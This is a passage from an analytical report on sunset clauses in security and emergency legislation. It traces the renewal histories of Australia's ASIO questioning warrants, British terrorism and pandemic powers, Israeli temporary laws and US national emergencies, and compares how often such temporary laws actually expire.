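Canada's investigative hearings served criminal investigations, whereas ASIO collects intelligence. Blackbourn and McGarrity consider this the basic problem with the Australian law. Police investigate crimes defined by statute, and the courts can check their work. An intelligence agency looks for possible future threats, mostly in secret and with much less outside supervision.

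Anyone ASIO questions commits an offence if they unlawfully reveal the warrant or what happened during the questioning, as does anyone else who takes part. The person being questioned may contact a lawyer, but the prescribed authority can rule out a particular lawyer or remove one who disrupts the session.

Questioning can last 24 hours in total, or 40 with an interpreter. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Joint CCLs submission on ASIO Questioning warrants* objects that only time spent asking questions counts towards the limit, so the whole process can take much longer. ASIO can also obtain repeated warrants for the same person. The submission therefore calls the remaining questioning warrants a "softer form" of detention warrant.

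### Twenty warrants in 22 years

ASIO obtained 15 questioning warrants between 2003 and the first expiry date in 2006. It obtained only one more before 2020, in the year ending June 2010. It obtained another four in the financial years 2020–21 and 2021–22, covering three people, two in espionage cases and one in a terrorism case, and none in the next three years. The Strategist's *ASIO’s compulsory questioning powers could be permanent and broader* also gives a total of 20.

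ASIO never used the detention power. Blackbourn and McGarrity wrote in August 2016 that it had never sought a detention warrant, and it obtained no questioning or detention warrants from then until the power was abolished in 2020.

In 2003 the government promised that ASIO would use the warrants "rarely and only in extreme circumstances", so a low total does not show that the powers failed. It is harder to explain why three quarters of the warrants date from the first three years. Strict legal conditions were probably not the main reason for the later decline, since ASIO sought no warrants in the years after Parliament dropped the "last resort" test in 2014.

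### A ten-year extension

The committee reviewed the powers in November 2005 and found them useful, but thought they "should not be seen as a permanent part of the Australian legal landscape". It recommended a five-year extension and 18 other measures, mostly to improve safeguards and clarify the law. The government accepted six of the 19 recommendations in full and six in part, and it extended the powers for ten years instead of five.

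The longer term had a large effect on oversight. According to the committee, now called the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, Parliament did not review the questioning and detention powers in full again until 2018. Until then, most of the detailed review came from outside Parliament.

### The Monitor's reports

The office of Independent National Security Legislation Monitor dates from 2010. Its first holder, the barrister Bret Walker, read the files on every questioning warrant and discussed them with the agencies, so he had enough information to judge whether the powers worked. He then published a declassified report in December 2012.

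Walker concluded that questioning warrants were effective and worth keeping. He called some of the safeguards "impressive" and made nine recommendations on the questioning power. He recommended repealing detention warrants because nobody had shown him a situation, "hypothetical or real", in which less restrictive methods would not work.

The Monitor's main limitation is that he can only recommend changes. Parliament took up some of Walker's advice in the Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment (Foreign Fighters) Act 2014, which it passed while Islamic State was recruiting foreigners to fight in Syria and Iraq. The act replaced the "last resort" test with a requirement that a warrant be reasonable in the circumstances, taking into account any other methods likely to be as effective. Walker had wanted this change because opportunities to collect intelligence can arise suddenly. The act also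 made it an offence to destroy or tamper with records that a questioning warrant required someone to produce.

Blackbourn and McGarrity count six of the nine recommendations as limits on the questioning power. Parliament adopted only one of the six, removing a special rule on when police could kill someone trying to avoid custody under a warrant, and it left the detention power in place. The government was therefore much more willing to accept Walker's advice when that advice made the powers easier to use.

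The government's 2014 bill would have extended the powers by ten years, to July 2026, and postponed the next committee review until January 2026. The committee objected, and Parliament extended the powers only to 7 September 2018. The act required the Monitor and the committee to conduct new reviews before that date. (Blackbourn and McGarrity describe this as a three-year extension, but it added just over two years to the old expiry date.)

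Blackbourn and McGarrity criticize this arrangement as "forum shopping", because Parliament already had Walker's report and they expected overlapping reviews to let politicians choose whichever advice they liked. The next two reviews both recommended abolishing the detention power, so they did not give ministers that choice on detention.

Walker's successor, Roger Gyles, reported in October 2016, almost a year early. He agreed that ASIO needed some power to compel answers, but found the existing provisions no longer fit for purpose. He wanted Parliament to abolish detention warrants and model the questioning power on that of Australia's criminal intelligence commission. He also recommended that the new power have no sunset clause, so he evidently did not think the expiry date was an important safeguard.

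### What Parliament repealed and added in 2020

The committee reached the same conclusion on detention in March 2018. It recommended a one-year extension so that the government could draft a new law, and Parliament then added a second year. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Act 2020 abolished the detention warrants, eight years after Walker advised abolishing them and four years after Gyles did.

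The act also allowed ASIO to question adults about espionage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence. Previously, it could question people only about terrorism offences. The act lowered the minimum age from 16 to 14, but ASIO can question people under 18 only about politically motivated violence, and the conditions for their warrants are stricter. Before issuing one, the Attorney-General must have reasonable grounds to believe that the young person has likely engaged, is likely engaging or is likely about to engage in activities connected with such violence.

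Parliament also removed the independent authority that had issued the warrants. The Attorney-General now issues them directly, in some circumstances orally. Experienced lawyers who had never been judges became eligible to supervise the questioning on the same terms as former judges. Parliament replaced the detention power with a police power to apprehend someone and bring them to the questioning.

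The act meets the definition of a reform renewal because it abolished seven-day detention, a power ASIO had never used. But it also expanded ASIO's questioning power in several ways. ASIO obtained four questioning warrants in the first two financial years under the new law, compared with one in the previous thirteen years. At least two of the four concerned espionage, for which questioning warrants were not available before 2020.

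| Year of law | New expiry date | Review before it | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 22 July 2016 | Committee, 2005, recommended five years | Some of the changes the committee recommended |
| 2014 | 7 September 2018 | Monitor, 2012; committee report on the bill, 2014 | Easier to obtain a questioning warrant |
| 2018 | 7 September 2019 | Monitor, 2016; committee, 2018 | None |
| 2019 | 7 September 2020 | Same reviews as in 2018 | None |
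| 2020 | 7 September 2025 | Same reviews as in 2018 | Detention abolished; questioning widened |
| 2025 | 7 March 2027 | Committee report without evidence, 2025 | None |
| 2026 | Three years after the law takes effect | Committee, 2026, recommended permanence | Questioning widened; some new safeguards |

### The 2025 bills

The committee began its next review in September 2023, two years before the deadline. It received 12 submissions and held a public hearing, but the review ended without a report when the House of Representatives was dissolved in March 2025 for an election.

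The submissions differed on the expiry date, even within the government. ASIO asked for another five years. The Department of Home Affairs wanted to replace the date with regular reviews. The Australian Human Rights Commission recommended letting the powers expire.

In July 2025 the Labor government introduced two bills. The first only postponed the expiry date by 18 months, to 7 March 2027. The second would have made the questioning power permanent and extended it to sabotage, the promotion of communal violence, attacks on Australia's defence system, and serious threats to its borders.

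The minister referred both bills to the new committee on 26 August, twelve days before the powers were due to expire. The committee took no evidence on the extension because so little time was left, according to its *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* (2025). It reported on 28 August, and both houses had passed the bill by 4 September, three days before the expiry date.

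The committee studied the second bill for longer. In February 2026 it supported removing the expiry date, a change its predecessor had opposed in 2005. Its chair, Senator Raff Ciccone, called the system necessary and "largely fit for purpose" in the committee's *PJCIS Media Release*. In the debate on the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*, Alex Hawke, speaking for the opposition, also preferred making the powers permanent to extending them repeatedly.

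Wallace, another member of parliament, argued in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025 Second Reading* that the word "permanent" mattered little, because Parliament can amend any law at any time. That is true, but the history of the detention power suggests that Parliament may not do so without a deadline. Ministers ignored Walker's recommendation when they amended the law in 2014, and acted only after two more reviews, both tied to the 2018 expiry date.

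The committee also asked that the act require the prescribed authority to give written reasons for removing a lawyer, and that it reserve the supervising role for former senior judges whenever one was available. In its April response, the Australian Government (2026) agreed in principle but chose to put both safeguards in ASIO's statement of procedures instead. ASIO prepares that document and the Attorney-General approves it, so a later government could weaken them without passing a new law.

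### A new deadline instead of permanence

In June 2026 the government dropped its plan to make the power permanent. Parliament passed the second bill on 20 August with a sunset clause set for three years after the law takes effect, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026). Caldron Pool's *The Senate Just Supercharged the ASIO Surveillance State Despite Free-Speech Warnings* reports that the Senate vote was 26 to 15.

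Sydney Criminal Lawyers attributes the retreat to public opposition and resistance in Parliament. The Greens' *Labor and Coalition to guillotine super-sized ASIO secret interrogation powers* (2026) likewise claims that community pressure "forced" the government to restore an expiry date. Pressure probably played some part, but the government may not have needed the concession to pass the bill. In February the opposition had supported making the powers permanent, and it still supported the bill in August.

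The Greens had less success with the rest of the bill, and debate in the Senate was limited to about an hour. In their statement, they also described politically motivated violence as a new ground for questioning, although the 2020 act had already added it. The new grounds were the four subjects in the government's original bill.

ASIO had not asked for all four. It told the committee during the lapsed review that using questioning warrants for border security would not be "necessary or reasonable". Home Affairs also advised against including border security, but Parliament did so. ASIO had suggested in May 2024 that Parliament abolish warrants for people under 18, but the 2026 law kept the minimum age at 14.

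The law did add some safeguards. Only a former senior judge can supervise the questioning of someone who faces a related charge or soon will. ASIO must tell the Attorney-General about any breach of a warrant or of the rules for carrying it out. Soldiers, public servants and members of parliament can no longer serve as prescribed authorities.

### Did the expiry dates lead to better scrutiny?

In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013) found that only two federal anti-terrorism laws had a sunset clause. They proposed judging sunset clauses by their effect on scrutiny before a law passes and by whether the clauses lead to rigorous and meaningful review afterwards.

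The ASIO powers received unusually thorough scrutiny before Parliament passed them, but little of this was because of the expiry date. Three committee inquiries examined the original bill in 2002, before the government accepted the date. Blackbourn and McGarrity consider the clause mainly a concession to win the opposition's support, and they argue that it did not even make Parliament consider the powers carefully at the first renewal.

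*Do sunset clauses work* (2016), a paper on two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws, concludes that the clauses were ineffective at helping parliaments hold governments to account.

Blackbourn and McGarrity predicted in 2016 that the expiry date and its reviews were unlikely to have any meaningful effect. The later history of the ASIO powers supports a slightly more favourable view. Parliament abolished detention warrants in 2020, and the reviews before the 2018 deadline helped bring this about. ASIO and the government also used those reviews to ask for wider powers, most of which Parliament granted.

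The next deadline may be as rushed as the one in 2025. The second bill originally called for another committee review within three years of the law taking effect. If Parliament kept that timetable when it restored the expiry date, the review could still be under way when the questioning power is due to expire.

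## United Kingdom: terrorism and pandemic powers under renewal votes, 1974 to 2026

British governments have usually needed only a continuation order to renew expiring powers, whereas Australia's Parliament had to pass a new act each time it extended the questioning power. Each house can approve or reject a continuation order but not amend it. These orders kept some terrorism powers in force for decades after 1974, but two of the terrorism powers lapsed permanently, and most of the pandemic provisions of 2020 ended within two years.

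Earlier British emergency laws lasted for much shorter periods. From 1689 Parliament passed a series of acts suspending habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court decide whether their detention is lawful. Prospect puts the average duration of the acts up to 1777 at five months.

### The Prevention of Terrorism Acts

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and let the police hold terrorism suspects without charge for up to seven days, the last five of which required a minister's approval. It also created exclusion orders, which let ministers remove people, including British citizens, from Great Britain to Northern Ireland without a trial.

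The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 was due to expire after six months. Parliament renewed it twice, then passed a new version in 1976 that needed yearly renewal. The 1984 version could last no more than five years, even if renewed every year, so the government had to pass a new bill, which members could amend, to keep the powers any longer. The 1989 version kept the yearly votes but dropped the five-year limit. Lord Jellicoe, who had proposed that limit after reviewing the law in 1983, also wanted to remove "Temporary Provisions" from the title, but ministers kept the words.

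Labour, whose government had introduced the 1974 act, voted against renewal for more than a decade in opposition. The Conservatives had a majority and passed every renewal order.

One power did expire. In 1987 another official reviewer, Viscount Colville, recommended giving up exclusion orders, but the government kept them. After Labour returned to office in 1997, the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, cancelled the remaining orders. In March 1998 he asked Parliament to renew the rest of the act without them, which was possible because a continuation order could cover only part of the act. (The "temporary exclusion orders" that Parliament created in 2015 are a different power, which controls how British suspects return from abroad.)

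Parliament made most of the other powers permanent in the Terrorism Act 2000, which replaced the 1989 act in February 2001. By then, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely settled the conflict in Northern Ireland, which was the original emergency. The government argued that it also needed the powers against international terrorism and violent groups within Britain, and the new act covered both.

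In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain violated the right to liberty by holding suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. The government formally opted out of that obligation and kept the seven-day limit. In yearly votes over the next twelve years, Parliament kept renewing ministers' power to approve the longer detentions, until the 2000 act gave the decision to judges.

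### Detention without trial and control orders

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, passed in December 2001, let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if he could not deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. The power initially lasted 15 months and then needed renewal every year. It was also set to end in November 2006, and no continuation order could extend it past that date.

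Parliament renewed the power in March 2003 and March 2004. Only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in the 2003 debate, according to legal scholar Jessie Blackbourn's blog post *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016). Before the second renewal, a committee of senior politicians had called on the government to replace the power urgently.

On 16 December 2004 the judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the detention power was incompatible with human rights law. They objected that it applied only to foreigners, although British citizens could pose the same threat. The ruling did not cancel the power or free the detainees. But the power was due to expire in mid-March, and to keep it ministers would have had to ask both houses of Parliament to renew it despite the ruling. In January 2005 the Home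 Secretary, Charles Clarke, announced that he would replace it.

The ruling was the main reason the power ended, but the expiry date limited how long the government could delay. The power's replacement, the control order, became law on 11 March 2005 after the two houses argued over the bill for more than thirty hours. Control orders were less severe than prison, but ministers could also impose them on British citizens, so they removed the discrimination partly by exposing more people to restrictions without trial.

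Only 13 members of the Commons attended the first annual debate on renewing control orders, in 2006. Opposition was stronger in the Lords, which by convention does not reject renewal orders. The Lords defeated a motion against renewal by 135 votes to 48 in 2009, and another by only 57 to 49 in 2010. Parliament renewed control orders six times.

Another court ruling led to a temporary law that a continuation order could not extend. In January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that the Treasury used to freeze terrorism suspects' assets, because ministers had made them without proper authority from Parliament. Within two weeks Parliament passed a temporary act to keep the assets frozen. Molloy (2020) cites the act as an example of a fixed expiry date, 31 December 2010. To keep the powers after that date, the government had to bring a full bill. Parliament passed a permanent replacement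 that December, with a stricter test for freezing assets for more than 30 days.

### How 28-day detention ended

In 2003 Parliament doubled the limit on detention before charge from seven days to 14. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for 90 days, arguing that the police needed more time to search computers and trace contacts abroad. The Commons rejected this by 322 votes to 291, Blair's first defeat there as prime minister, and agreed to 28 days.

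The longer limit took effect in July 2006, and Parliament renewed it in 2007, 2008 and 2009. In 2008, Gordon Brown's government also tried to raise the limit to 42 days. The proposal passed the Commons by nine votes, but the Lords rejected it by 309 to 118 and ministers dropped it.

The police held 11 people for more than 14 days, all in the first year. Most were suspects in a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners in August 2006. Six of the 11 spent almost the full 28 days in custody, and the police released three of those six without charge.

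Lack of use did not end the power immediately. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* quotes Baroness Neville-Jones, then a Conservative spokeswoman, who said in the 2009 debate that she could not support a change with implications for security after a "short and incomplete debate". She presumably meant a return to 14 days. If so, the lack of information helped the government keep the power.

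The decision came after a change of government in May 2010, when the Conservatives formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats. Both parties had opposed the 90-day and 42-day plans. Neville-Jones became security minister. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, asked Parliament to extend the 28-day limit for only six months while she reviewed counter-terrorism powers. Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, oversaw the review. On 20 January 2011 another minister, Damian Green, told the Commons that the government would not seek a further extension. The limit fell back to 14 days at the end of 24 January.

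The review concluded that 14 days should be the normal limit on detention, because the police had not needed longer since 2007. It accepted that they might need 28 days in a future emergency, so the government drafted bills that Parliament could pass quickly. A parliamentary committee doubted that this would work, because members could hardly debate the need for longer detention without discussing suspects who might soon face trial.

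The power had rarely been used, which helped the case for letting it lapse, but the German and Australian governments kept powers that nobody had used. The existing 14-day rule made the British decision easier, because ministers were giving up only the third and fourth weeks of detention and the police could still arrest and question suspects.

The coalition could have repealed the 28-day limit even if it had had no expiry date, and it did repeal it in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The expiry date ended the limit about 15 months earlier, without a new bill, but ministers could have restored it with another order until the repeal. The 2012 act left ministers an emergency power to return to 28 days for up to three months, but only if Parliament has been dissolved for an election or the new one has not yet formally opened.

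### A renewal without debate in the Commons

Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs) replaced control orders in December 2011. The Home Secretary can use them to restrict where suspects live and travel and whom they contact, without charging them with a crime. At first a TPIM could last no more than two years and, unlike a control order, could not force someone to move to another town. Parliament passed separate acts between renewals to restore forced relocation in 2015 and raise the limit to five years in 2021.

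The government needs to renew the TPIM powers only every five years. When Parliament considered the original bill in 2011, the MP Richard Fuller asked whether those renewals would be more thorough than the yearly ones, which he called "on-the-nod". The minister, James Brokenshire, said he expected "a considered review".

On 26 October 2016 a small Commons committee discussed the first renewal for 32 minutes. The Home Office had published figures on the use of TPIMs an hour and a half earlier, and opposition members seemed unaware of them. Richard Arkless of the Scottish National Party complained that nobody had told the committee how effective the measures had been, but his party did not force a vote, and Labour supported the order. The full Commons approved it on 31 October without debate. PSA Parliaments calls the lack of debate unusual even by the standards of earlier renewals, most of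 which got at least a short one. The Lords also approved the order.

The *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* (2021) moved the expiry date to 13 December 2026. The government put forward a third order in autumn 2026. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) included a paragraph on the draft for information but did not list it as needing the House's special attention. Ministers have since made the order, so both houses must have approved the draft. The order appeared on 27 November, 16 days before the powers would have expired. Each renewal can last up to five years, so the next deadline is no later than December 2031.

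Ministers rarely use the measures. The security minister's statement *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that two notices were in force on 30 November 2025 and that the government had issued no new ones in the previous three months. Similar measures against people suspected of working for foreign states have been available since December 2023. The government had not used them by April 2026, according to the Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026).

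Ministers gave up 28-day detention but kept TPIMs, even though TPIMs were also little used. One reason may be that no milder version would remain if the powers lapsed. Ministers would have to lift the restrictions on people they consider dangerous but cannot prosecute, and would get the blame if one of them carried out an attack. The official threat level was also "severe" in October 2026, meaning an attack was highly likely within six months, according to the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025 (accessible)* (2026).

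The government kept a tougher version of TPIMs in reserve, as it did with 28-day detention, by drafting a bill that Parliament would have to pass before anyone could use the "enhanced" measures. The act's *Explanatory Notes* (2011) describe an exception for urgent cases between the end of one Parliament and the first Queen's Speech of the next, when a minister can introduce the measures by order. Notices under such an order last at most 90 days, according to the note on *Section 26*.

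| Power | In force | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powers in the Prevention of Terrorism Acts | 1974–2001 | Every six months, then yearly; new acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989 | Permanent law replaced them |
| Exclusion orders | 1974–1998 | As above | Lasting expiry |
| Detention of foreign suspects without trial | 2001–2005 | Two | Control orders replaced it |
| Control orders | 2005–2011 | Six | TPIMs replaced them |
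| Detention before charge for 28 days | 2006–2011 | Four | Lasting expiry; limit returned to 14 days |
| Temporary asset-freezing act | February–December 2010 | None | Permanent law replaced it |
| TPIMs | Since 2011 | Three | Still in force |

### The Coronavirus Act

The Coronavirus Act of March 2020 created dozens of temporary powers for ministers, courts, police and health services. Most were to last two years, though ministers could end them early or extend them by six months. The government also accepted an amendment requiring the Commons to vote every six months on whether the temporary provisions should continue. Members had to accept or reject the provisions as a package. If they voted against, ministers had 21 days to end the powers.

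The government won the first vote by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and the second by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 the Commons approved the third motion without a recorded vote.

At the first vote, many Conservatives were more concerned about lockdown rules, which ministers often introduced before Parliament voted on them. The Speaker did not allow an amendment on this, but the rebels had enough support to worry the government. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that the Commons would vote in advance on major national restrictions "wherever possible". As with the American surveillance bill of 2020, the renewal gave politicians a chance to bargain over powers that were not due to expire.

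Ministers also announced around each vote that they would end some provisions early. In September 2020 they dropped a rule, which they had never brought into force in England, that would have let one doctor instead of two recommend detaining a mental health patient. They announced the end of 12 more provisions before the vote in March 2021. That autumn they gave up powers to close schools, ban gatherings and detain people who might be infectious. The police had repeatedly misused the detention power against people who broke lockdown rules, and prosecutors who reviewed the charges found that every one was wrong.

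By the end of 2021 ministers had ended about half of the roughly forty temporary provisions under Westminster's control. They could have done this without the six-monthly votes, but each vote was an occasion to decide which provisions they still needed. Most of the others expired at the end of 24 March 2022. A few, mainly on courts and inquests, continued for another six months while Parliament passed replacements.

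The expiry made less difference to lockdown powers than the act's reputation might suggest. Ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which is permanent. They can still use it to close businesses and restrict gatherings in an epidemic, and magistrates can still order the detention of an infectious person. Other laws kept several of the temporary changes:

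| Subject | What continued after the Coronavirus Act | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal courts | Taking part in hearings by video or audio link | Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 |
| Inquests | No jury required for suspected COVID-19 deaths, for a limited time | Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 |
| Cremation | No second medical certificate required | Cremation regulations of 2022 |
| Business rents | Temporary protection for tenants with debts from forced closures | Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022 |
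| Public health in Scotland | Ministers' power to impose restrictions in an epidemic | Coronavirus (Recovery and Reform) (Scotland) Act 2022 |

Most of these changes were administrative, and the cremation rule made life easier for bereaved families. The public health power given to Scottish ministers was much broader, but ministers in England already had roughly the same power under the 1984 act.

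Scotland also had its own coronavirus act, which was set to last six months and could be extended twice, by six months each time. In April 2020 Prospect called the resulting 18 months "the absolute limit". In June 2021, three months before that limit, the Scottish Parliament passed another act that let some measures expire and extended the rest to March 2022, with the option of six more months.

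## How often temporary laws expire: counts across many statutes

Two of the seven temporary terrorism powers that Britain has created since 1974 expired for good. Seven powers are too few to show how often temporary laws end in general, and few researchers have tried to count on a larger scale. One of the first systematic counts comes from Israel, where officials label temporary laws, which makes them easy to find.

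### Israel's temporary laws since 1949

An Israeli temporary law goes through the same readings and committee stage as any other statute, but ends on a set date unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, extends it. Under the justice ministry's drafting manual, officials should add the words "temporary provision" to the title. In *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה* ("The Finest Hour of Temporary Provisions"), Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) used this label to search the national legislation database for temporary laws passed between February 1949 and June 2018.

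The search requires no judgement about what a law contains, so anyone who repeats it should get the same result. It misses laws that lack the label, such as the 1999 ban on human cloning, which first ran for five years. The two legal scholars compared the label with other ways of finding temporary laws and concluded that it missed few of them and did not include permanent ones. The real numbers are therefore probably slightly higher.

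| Period | Temporary laws | Share of all laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1958 | 23 | 3.9% |
| 1959–1968 | 21 | 3.5% |
| 1969–1978 | 52 | 6.2% |
| 1979–1988 | 74 | 10.5% |
| 1989–1998 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1999–2008 | 165 | 12.1% |
| 2009–June 2018 | 172 | 12.8% |

The Knesset passed more temporary laws in the last of these periods than in its first forty years. An earlier summary of the research, by Bar-Siman-Tov, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, measures the growth by parliament instead of by decade. Temporary laws made up 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset and 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. (The 2019 article gives 15.6% for the nineteenth, probably because the database had been corrected in the meantime.)

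The pandemic pushed the share much higher. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, counted 50 temporary laws among the 74 that the twenty-third Knesset passed in its first eight months. Some dealt with the virus, but the governing coalition was also badly divided, and ministers sometimes settled for a temporary law when they could not agree on a permanent one.

These figures contradict the common assumption among legal scholars that temporary laws are rare, but they do not show how many of the laws ended. Some of the growth may come from renewals, because an act that extends a temporary law usually has "temporary provision" in its title too, so the search would count it as another temporary law.

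### What happened to 68 of them

Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018) examines in detail what became of 68 Israeli temporary laws. He and Harari-Heit do not claim that the 68 are representative of all Israeli temporary laws. The 68 include 27 laws that responded to an emergency or another problem that legislators expected to be temporary, 12 that tested a policy, and 10 that dealt with a single event, such as one round of local elections.

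By March 2016, 53 of the 68 laws (78%) were no longer in force. The Knesset had extended 30 of the laws at least once, and about 20 of those more than once. Of the 15 laws still in force, five were more than ten years old.

The laws lasted about five years on average, a good deal longer than the Knesset had originally planned for most of them. In the 46 laws that set a date or a fixed number of years, the first term averaged about a year and eight months. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different groups. Without one law, on registering public housing, the five-year average would fall to a little over four years. The Knesset passed that law in 1964 to last only until certain buildings were finished, but kept moving the cut-off date for construction, and the law was still in force 54 years later.

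Sources disagreed on how many of the 68 laws were still in force. The national legislation database listed 23 as current, and the legal database Nevo listed 18. Bar-Siman-Tov counted 15 after checking each law's latest expiry date and looking for extensions. Part of the difference comes from laws that contain both temporary and permanent sections. Expired laws also remain in the statute book until the Knesset formally repeals them, and ministries sometimes prefer to leave them there. In 2011 the finance ministry resisted the repeal of an expired cut to public employees' holiday pay. Moshe Gafni, the chairman of the finance committee, suspected that the ministry wanted to be able to revive the cut later by changing a date.

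Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that temporary legislation may be a useful tool for ending policies, contrary to the view that "the sun rarely sets on sunset legislation". The 78% figure is real evidence against that view, but some of the laws, such as one on financing a single set of elections, would have become useless even without an expiry date. Excluding the ten laws about single events, and assuming that all ten had ended, lowers the share only to 74%, so they do not explain the result.

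The 27 laws on emergencies and passing problems are the group closest to this report's subject. Only 15 laws survived across all groups, so at least 12 of these 27, or 44%, ended. But this group also covers inflation, unemployment and housing shortages, so the figure is not an expiry rate for security laws.

### The citizenship law of 2003

The Citizenship and Entry into Israel Law, Israel's best-known temporary security law, has lasted far longer than average. Under the law, Palestinians from the occupied territories generally cannot live in Israel with their Israeli spouses. The Knesset passed it for one year in 2003, during the second intifada. Ministers described it as an emergency measure, and the attorney general told a Knesset committee that the time limit was the law's most important safeguard. By June 2018 the Knesset or the government had amended or extended it 19 times, according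 to Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit.

In July 2021 an extension failed on a 59 to 59 vote and the law lapsed. The Knesset passed a new version the following March. A researcher who checked the law at the end of 2021 would have recorded an expiry, although the same restrictions were back in force a few months later under a new statute.

Other temporary Israeli laws ended because permanent laws replaced them. A 2001 law let men volunteer for civilian national service as an experiment. By 2004 the government was calling the programme a success but still wanted to keep it temporary, which annoyed the committee considering the extension. Two years later the Knesset made the programme permanent under a different law.

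A 2006 law on detaining people suspected of security offences had a similar history. The Knesset first passed it for about 18 months, to fill a gap until a general counter-terrorism law was ready. When that term ran out, the government asked for another 18 months. The committee gave it three years, because members expected the general law to take that long and did not want to extend the temporary one again. The Knesset still had to extend it at least twice more before passing the general law, which covered the same subject, in 2016.

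### Why anti-terrorism laws give a different result

John Finn's *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2009), a comparison of anti-terrorism laws, finds by contrast that such laws very rarely expire. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit cite it among several works that describe temporary laws as permanent in practice.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of law. Finn selected laws by subject, while the Israeli laws range from security detention to book prices. A legislature can let a pricing experiment end without fear of being blamed for an attack. Finn's conclusion is therefore more relevant to surveillance and detention powers, and the Israeli figures are more useful for judging whether expiry dates work at all.

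A comparison limited to anti-terrorism laws has few cases. McGarrity and colleagues, for example, found two Australian laws, so whether one of them expired would change the national expiry rate by fifty percentage points. Even a comparison of several countries may cover only a dozen or so powers.

### American state agencies

The largest American experiment with expiry dates covered state agencies rather than security powers. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Under these laws, officials review an agency's work before a set date, and the agency closes on that date unless the legislature votes to keep it.

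The share of agencies that a state abolishes depends heavily on which ones it reviews. Molloy and colleagues describe four systems. Some states review all statutory agencies on a fixed schedule, some review only licensing and regulatory boards, some review agencies selected in advance, and some let the legislature decide each time what to review. A legislature that decides each time will probably choose agencies it already wants to close, which raises the share abolished without making the expiry dates any more effective. A single percentage for all the states would combine these different systems.

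Texas has one of the best-known sunset programmes. Since 1977 it has abolished roughly forty agencies and merged roughly fifty others or transferred their work. Counting the second group as closures would more than double the total, but another agency usually took over the work. The record shows that legislators will use a deadline to close a public body. It is weaker evidence about surveillance powers, since closing a small licensing board carries little political risk.

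Some governments apply expiry dates to routine rules on an even larger scale. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 ends most regulations and similar instruments after ten years unless the government exempts them or postpones the date. Molloy and colleagues report that an official review found the system worked well overall. In a national count that combined these rules with anti-terrorism powers, the routine rules would determine almost the whole result.

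### National emergencies in the United States

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 provides a longer record of emergency powers. A president who declares a national emergency can use special powers that Congress has placed in many other statutes. Each emergency ends after a year unless, in the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Congress does not have to approve the continuation.

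The president holds these powers and can extend them alone, so this arrangement is not a sunset clause in the sense used here. Congress can end an emergency with a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019, Trump vetoed two resolutions that would have ended the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored this duty for more than forty years.

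By early 2019, before the border emergency, presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act. Of these, 31 were still in force and 27, or 47%, had ended. Presidents have declared many more since, including several in the first months of Trump's second term in 2025. The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has continued it.

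The 47% overstates the effect of the yearly deadline, since many emergencies ended in other ways. President Obama let his swine flu emergency of October 2009 expire after a year. But President Biden cancelled the border emergency on 20 January 2021, the day he took office, and would have done so without the deadline. In April 2023 he signed a congressional resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it himself.

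Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions against foreign governments, groups or individuals. Ending one can mean lifting the sanctions, so a president who lets an emergency expire may appear to be conceding to a hostile government. The record is therefore a poor guide to how long emergency powers over Americans would last.

### The problem of the denominator

An expiry rate divides the number of endings by the number of chances to end, and researchers have to define both. Of the 16 PATRIOT Act provisions with an expiry date, none ended at the first deadline, and two had lapsed by 2020. Counting every deadline, rather than each power once, gives more weight to the powers that a legislature renews most often. The Iranian emergency is a single emergency that has never ended, but it adds more than forty renewals to a count of deadlines. Canada's preventive arrest power lapsed at every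 deadline, but it has been in force for more than half the time since 2001.

Whether replaced laws count as ended makes an even larger difference. The Israeli figure of 78% includes all laws no longer in force, even those that were replaced. By that standard, six of the seven British terrorism powers have ended, a higher share than in Israel. Only two of the seven ended without an equivalent power replacing them.

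| Record | What counts as an ending | Ended | Share |
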